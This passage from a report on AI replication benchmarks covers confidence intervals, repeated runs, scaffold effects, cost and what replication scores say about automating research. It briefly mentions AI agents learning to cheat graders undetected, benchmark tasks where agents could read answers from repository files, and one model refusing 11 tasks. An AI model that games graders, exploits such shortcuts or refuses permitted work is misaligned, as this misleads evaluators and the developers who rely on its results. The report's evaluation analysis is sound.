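The large deduction removes almost half of the honest agent's score. A deduction may not change behaviour during a test, since the rule in BaitBench had only a small effect. Deductions matter more when developers train an agent on the scores, as Falck and colleagues did with Replica tasks. Their judge averages integrity with four other criteria, so an attempt that gets zero for integrity could in principle still score 0.8. Cancelling the whole score would be safer, but an agent trained this way could learn to cheat in ways the judge does not detect. Developers should therefore use some checks only for testing.

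People should also review each disqualification before the builders publish it. For RECLAIM, that would mean reading 55 runs.

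## What a benchmark score shows about an agent

Even if the judge makes no mistakes and no agent games the benchmark, a success rate is an estimate from a limited number of papers, often with one attempt at each. In RECLAIM, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 27 of 100 papers. A different 100 papers from the same conference, or a second attempt at the same 100, would probably have given a different number.

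### An interval for 27 papers out of 100

A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ papers, with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p=0.27$ and $n=100$, the interval runs from 19% to 36%. It accounts for chance variation in which papers the builders drew and in the outcome of a single attempt, but not for mistakes by the judge.

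This table gives the intervals for all four RECLAIM agents and for each agent's gap to DeepSeek, treating the agents' results as independent.

| Agent | Papers reproduced | 95% interval | Gap to DeepSeek, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 19% to 36% | – |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 23 | 16% to 32% | 4 (−8 to 16) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13 | 8% to 21% | 14 (3 to 25) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10 | 6% to 17% | 17 (6 to 28) |

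DeepSeek is very likely better than Qwen and MiniMax, but its lead over Muse Spark could easily be luck. The intervals for DeepSeek and Qwen overlap slightly, but the interval for the gap between them excludes zero and is the better guide to whether they differ. This method can distinguish an agent that reproduces 27 papers from a rival only if the rival reproduces 15 or fewer, or about 41 or more. A benchmark would need about 1,800 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true reproduction rates of 27% and 23%.

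Because the agents attempted the same papers, a paired test can compare them better. It counts only the papers that one agent reproduced and the other didn't. Suppose one agent reproduces 27 papers and another 17. If 13 of those successes are shared, the first agent wins 14 of the 18 papers on which they differ, and equal agents would split at least that unevenly only about 3% of the time. If only five are shared, it wins 22 of 34, and the probability rises to about 12%. No amount of overlap would make DeepSeek's lead over Muse Spark convincing. Even if DeepSeek had reproduced all 23 of Muse Spark's papers plus four more, equal agents would produce a split as uneven as 4–0 one time in eight. Builders should publish the result for every paper so that readers can run this test.

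### How much a second attempt can change

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary when the same setup is run repeatedly. They tested three models, each in two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and pass its commands to the computer) and at two settings of sampling randomness. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for agents to fix, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

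The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The scores still varied when the model always chose the most probable token. Attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small differences led to different solutions. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, describes a task on which one run of a model scored zero and another finished the first stage before stalling. Its explanation is that tasks with more decisions give early differences more chances to grow. Replication tasks are also long, so they may be at least as variable.

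Builders can use figures like these to decide whether to buy more attempts or more papers. Let $\mu$ be an agent's average chance of success and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that chance between papers. With $n$ papers and $k$ attempts at each, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma^2+\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\sigma^2}{k}\right]$$

Only the second term, which comes from luck in each attempt, shrinks as $k$ grows. One of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average score of 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Multiplying $0.015^2$ by 500 tasks gives a variance of 0.11 from luck. The total variance, $\mu(1-\mu)$, was 0.23, so luck accounted for about half of it, though ten runs give only a rough estimate.

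If the share were the same in RECLAIM, five attempts per paper would narrow DeepSeek's margin from about ±8.7 points to ±6.7, and unlimited attempts would narrow it only to ±6.2. Spending the same 500 attempts on 500 different papers would narrow it to ±3.9. Adding papers therefore improves an estimate of performance on papers in general more than repeating attempts does, although each new paper also takes people time to prepare.

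Repeated attempts help more when the question is which agent is better on these 100 papers. The only uncertainty then comes from chance variation between attempts. Five attempts at each paper would reduce the margin of error on the gap between DeepSeek and Muse Spark from about ±8.5 points to ±3.8, just enough to detect a four-point lead.

Repeated attempts also show how dependable an agent is. In the combination above, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. The 52.9% figure makes the agent look best, but it is useful only if someone can tell which of the five attempts worked. RECLAIM's agents often couldn't tell whether they had succeeded, so a replication benchmark should use the average over attempts as its main score.

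### Counting papers instead of rubric items

Benchmarks with detailed rubrics can look far more precise than they are, because rubric items from the same paper tend to pass or fail together. If the training script crashes, for example, every result that depends on it fails. Treating PaperBench's 8,316 rubric items as independent would therefore understate the margin of error, giving only ±0.9 points for a score of 21%.

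The uncertainty should be calculated from how much scores differ between the 20 papers. If the paper scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin would be about ±7 points, nearly eight times as wide. For the same reason, running three attempts at each paper doesn't increase the sample size from 20 to 60.

When the scoring is too complicated for a formula, builders can use a bootstrap to see how much the score varies. They draw a new set of papers at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, recalculate the score, and do this thousands of times. It is important that they draw whole papers, with all of their items and attempts.

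### Cost, and budgets for people

A success rate also depends on how much the agent may spend. Salunkhe and colleagues report each agent's total cost, adding the cost of its tokens at the vendor's list price to that of its GPU time. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also recalculates its ranking at every budget, counting a run that hasn't finished within the budget as a failure. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, leads at the smallest budgets and Claude Opus 5.5 at the largest, a difference that a single ranking would hide. DeepSeek's lead is uncertain because the researchers had only lower bounds for its costs.

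Comparing agents with people is harder because they use different amounts of time and money. The 48-hour human score that Starace and colleagues reported for PaperBench came from the best of three attempts, so a fair comparison would use an agent's best of three attempts and allow more than the 12 hours agents had in the main tests. Even with equal hours, the costs would differ. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, 48 hours of human work costs $4,800, which would pay for 120 agent runs at $40 each. Benchmark builders can't settle in general whether to match time or money, but they can give people and agents the same papers and hardware, record the time and money each uses, and publish scores from several points during the attempts.

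Nadgir and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing people with and without an agent. Five evaluators made 50 attempts to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, 25 with GPT-5.4 and 25 without generative AI. The researchers assigned the papers at random and allowed three hours per attempt. Attempts without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true gap is probably larger, because five of the attempts without the agent reached the time limit and none of those with it did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with the agent, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started it.

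That is good evidence that the agent saved time, but the evaluators were five of the study's own authors, and nobody checked whether their results were correct. If the agent was quicker partly because it accepted wrong answers, this design would not show it.

### How CORE-Bench ran out of room

CORE-Bench shows how quickly a score can become uninformative. In the hardest version, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent gets a paper's code and data but no instructions for running them. It has to install the software, run the code, and answer questions from the output and figures. When Siegel and colleagues published the benchmark in 2024, their best agent solved 21% of the hard tasks.

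By late 2025, CORE-Bench's developers had declared the benchmark solved. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains that Nicholas Carlini, an outside researcher, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code, and got drastically better results than the developers had with their scaffold. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, scored 44% or 62% depending on the scaffold. Aigazine, a news site, reports that automatic grading gave Opus 4.5 78%, and that human review raised this to 95%. On 45 tasks, that means the grader had marked about eight correct answers wrong.

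Automatic grading can also give agents too much credit. METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, looked at agents' work on 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and found that working code often wasn't usable as it stood because it lacked tests or was of poor quality.

After CORE-Bench's scores had levelled off, Nadgir and colleagues read the agents' logs. They found 15 task errors that lower scores, including wrong reference answers, badly worded questions and tasks that no agent could solve. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts that raise scores, where an agent could read the answer from a file already in the repository. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to reveal these problems.

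They corrected or removed these tasks, added ten new ones, and tested again on the resulting 39. The scores stayed near the maximum, so shortcuts don't explain the rise. The best agent solved all 39, and several others solved 38. Scores were also high on 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering and physics, fields the original benchmark didn't cover.

The scaffold still made a large difference for some models:

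| Model | CORE-Agent, the benchmark's scaffold | Model developer's scaffold | OpenCode, an independent scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 95% | 85% |

Each task is worth 2.6 points and the models' reasoning settings varied between columns, so the smaller differences mean little. But GPT-5.4's 44-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Equal scores can also come from solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82% with both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.

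Nadgir and colleagues traced part of the scaffold effect to how agents responded to broken code. Agents that found the cause and fixed it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 68% for those that gave up on the original code and wrote their own. Agents fixed the code directly in 82% of cases with Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold, and in 49% with CORE-Agent. The gap in success rates was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because harder tasks may lead to more rewrites.

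A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a scaffold together. Salunkhe and colleagues ran every RECLAIM agent in one very simple scaffold, reasoning that an elaborate one would favour the models tuned for it. This is a sensible way to hold conditions equal, but a model that depends heavily on its own scaffold could still look much worse than it is, as GPT-5.4 did in CORE-Agent. Builders could run each model in both the shared scaffold and its own, and report both scores.

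### Where the strongest models stand

RECLAIM's builders tested only fairly cheap models, and CORE-Bench no longer separates the best models. Recent scores for stronger models come from other sciences. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) has 93 replication tasks built from papers in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics. All the experiments are computer simulations, but they run in specialised scientific software that an agent can easily misconfigure without getting an error message.

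Experts first reproduced each result, so the tasks are known to be feasible. The agent gets the paper, a specification, the software and a time limit of 4 to 72 hours. It returns a package that must regenerate its evidence from scratch on a clean system. GPT-5.6-sol, one of the models under test, then grades that evidence against a hidden rubric, using automatic checks to help. An attempt counts as a full reproduction if it earns more than 90% of the marks.

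| Model | Full reproductions (of 93) | Average marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13 (14%) | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12 (13%) | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 (12%) | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 9 (10%) | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7 (8%) | 53% |

The interval for a score of 13 out of 93 is 8% to 22%, so the order of these five is mostly uncertain. Fable 5.1 also refused 11 tasks, which Opus 5 did instead, so part of Fable 5.1's score comes from Opus 5. There were 71 tasks that none of the ten models fully reproduced.

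The agents usually built a reasonable model and ran it, but then failed to show that the result supported the paper. On average, they earned about 62% of the marks for modelling, about 62% for execution and 43% for validation. Only 53 of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution were full reproductions. In a task about coupling light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got every mark for execution but only 42% for validation.

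These results don't measure how often the same models would reproduce a machine learning paper, where the software is more familiar to them. They also depend on the 90% threshold, which is hard to meet when a typical task has 38 criteria. But the low rates don't mean the models are weak in general. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

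### Beating the authors' code

In FrontierCS 2, Mang and colleagues instead test whether an agent can improve on a published result. They take the code released with a computer science paper, delete the part that implements the paper's contribution, and give the agent the rest. The agent has five hours to write a replacement. It can submit versions to a judge and see a score for each, but it has no internet access and never sees the final tests. It passes only if its last version beats the deleted code on every measure and every final test, except for a few measures, such as image quality, where it only has to stay close to the original.

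Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%, with an interval of 44% to 71%. Every agent failed the same 16 tasks. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a later leaderboard of 20 models. Behind Opus, two Gemini 4 models passed 26 tasks each, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. No other model passed more than 11. The differences among the top five are too small to rank them reliably, but the gap between those five and the rest is large enough to separate the two groups.

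Agents beat authors in 58% of tasks on FrontierCS 2 and match them in 14% on another benchmark. The tasks and most of the models are different, and FrontierCS 2 also removes much of what makes replication hard by giving the agent a working repository and a score for each version it tries. The agent doesn't have to use the paper's method, so a pass isn't evidence that the method works as the paper says.

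This freedom makes the benchmark better at detecting new ideas. In one task, a client looks up a database entry without revealing which one. Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced a list of correction values in the server's reply with two checksums, a technique from disk storage. According to Faisal, this made lookups 27% smaller. Mang and colleagues found the idea only by reading the code, because another agent with a far smaller saving had scored slightly higher. The strict pass rule also hides good work. GPT-6 Astra made a video-generation method faster on every clip and, on average, more accurate, but failed because of image quality in two clips.

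### From replication to research

Benchmark builders often present replication as a step towards measuring whether AI can automate research. *ReplicationBench* (2025), a benchmark of astrophysics papers, argues that agents that replicate faithfully will probably do better open-ended research. Replication and original research require much the same engineering and checking, so an agent that can't replicate known results is unlikely to do original research well.

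Salunkhe and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI both report delegating more and more experiments to agents, while their researchers still judge which results to trust. A replication score is a fairly direct measure of how well an agent does the delegated work.

How much that would speed up research depends on what remains. If a share $f$ of a researcher's time goes on work that agents make $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes

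$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

times faster. Suppose the share is 60% and the speed-up is the 2.11 that Nadgir and colleagues measured. Research as a whole would then go about 1.5 times as fast. If agents did that 60% instantly, the figure would still be only 2.5, because the researcher would have to do the other 40% at the old speed.

Much of the research work that replication leaves out is choosing what to study. In a replication, the original authors have already found a question worth asking, picked a way to measure the answer, and discarded the ideas that didn't work. The agent also knows roughly what number to expect, so it can tell when to keep debugging. In original research, a disappointing result could come from a bug or a bad idea, and the researcher has to decide when to stop. Ding and colleagues cite a critique by Bisht and colleagues, who argue that current agents are useful assistants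 but unsuited to autonomous discovery, partly because they choose problems in a biased way.

The history of CORE-Bench supports some of this scepticism, because near-perfect scores for rerunning released code evidently didn't mean that AI could take over research. Agents had reached such scores by late 2025, but in 2026 Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise puts the GPT-5.6 models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

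That evidence doesn't settle whether harder replication would be a better guide. Opus 5 fully reproduced only 8% of the PaperBenchX tasks, so its failure to replace researchers could reflect weak execution, poor choice of questions, or both. Telling these explanations apart will require an agent that can reproduce most papers from their text alone. If that agent still can't do useful research without direction, weak execution was not the main obstacle.

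Replication isn't a prerequisite for every kind of research. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, although it fully reproduced only 14% of the PaperBenchX tasks. Mathematicians can check a proof without running an experiment, so this example doesn't carry over to machine learning, where most claims depend on experiments. A low replication score is a reason to doubt that an agent could work alone in that field, provided the papers were reproducible and the budget was adequate. A high score removes that doubt but doesn't show whether the agent would choose anything worth testing.

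A more direct test would give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent would have to design the study itself, and it couldn't find the answer online. But each grade would take hours of an expert's time, experts would disagree, and scores from a sample of ten or twenty papers would have very wide confidence intervals. The test also wouldn't show whether the agent can choose a good research question, because it would be given one.
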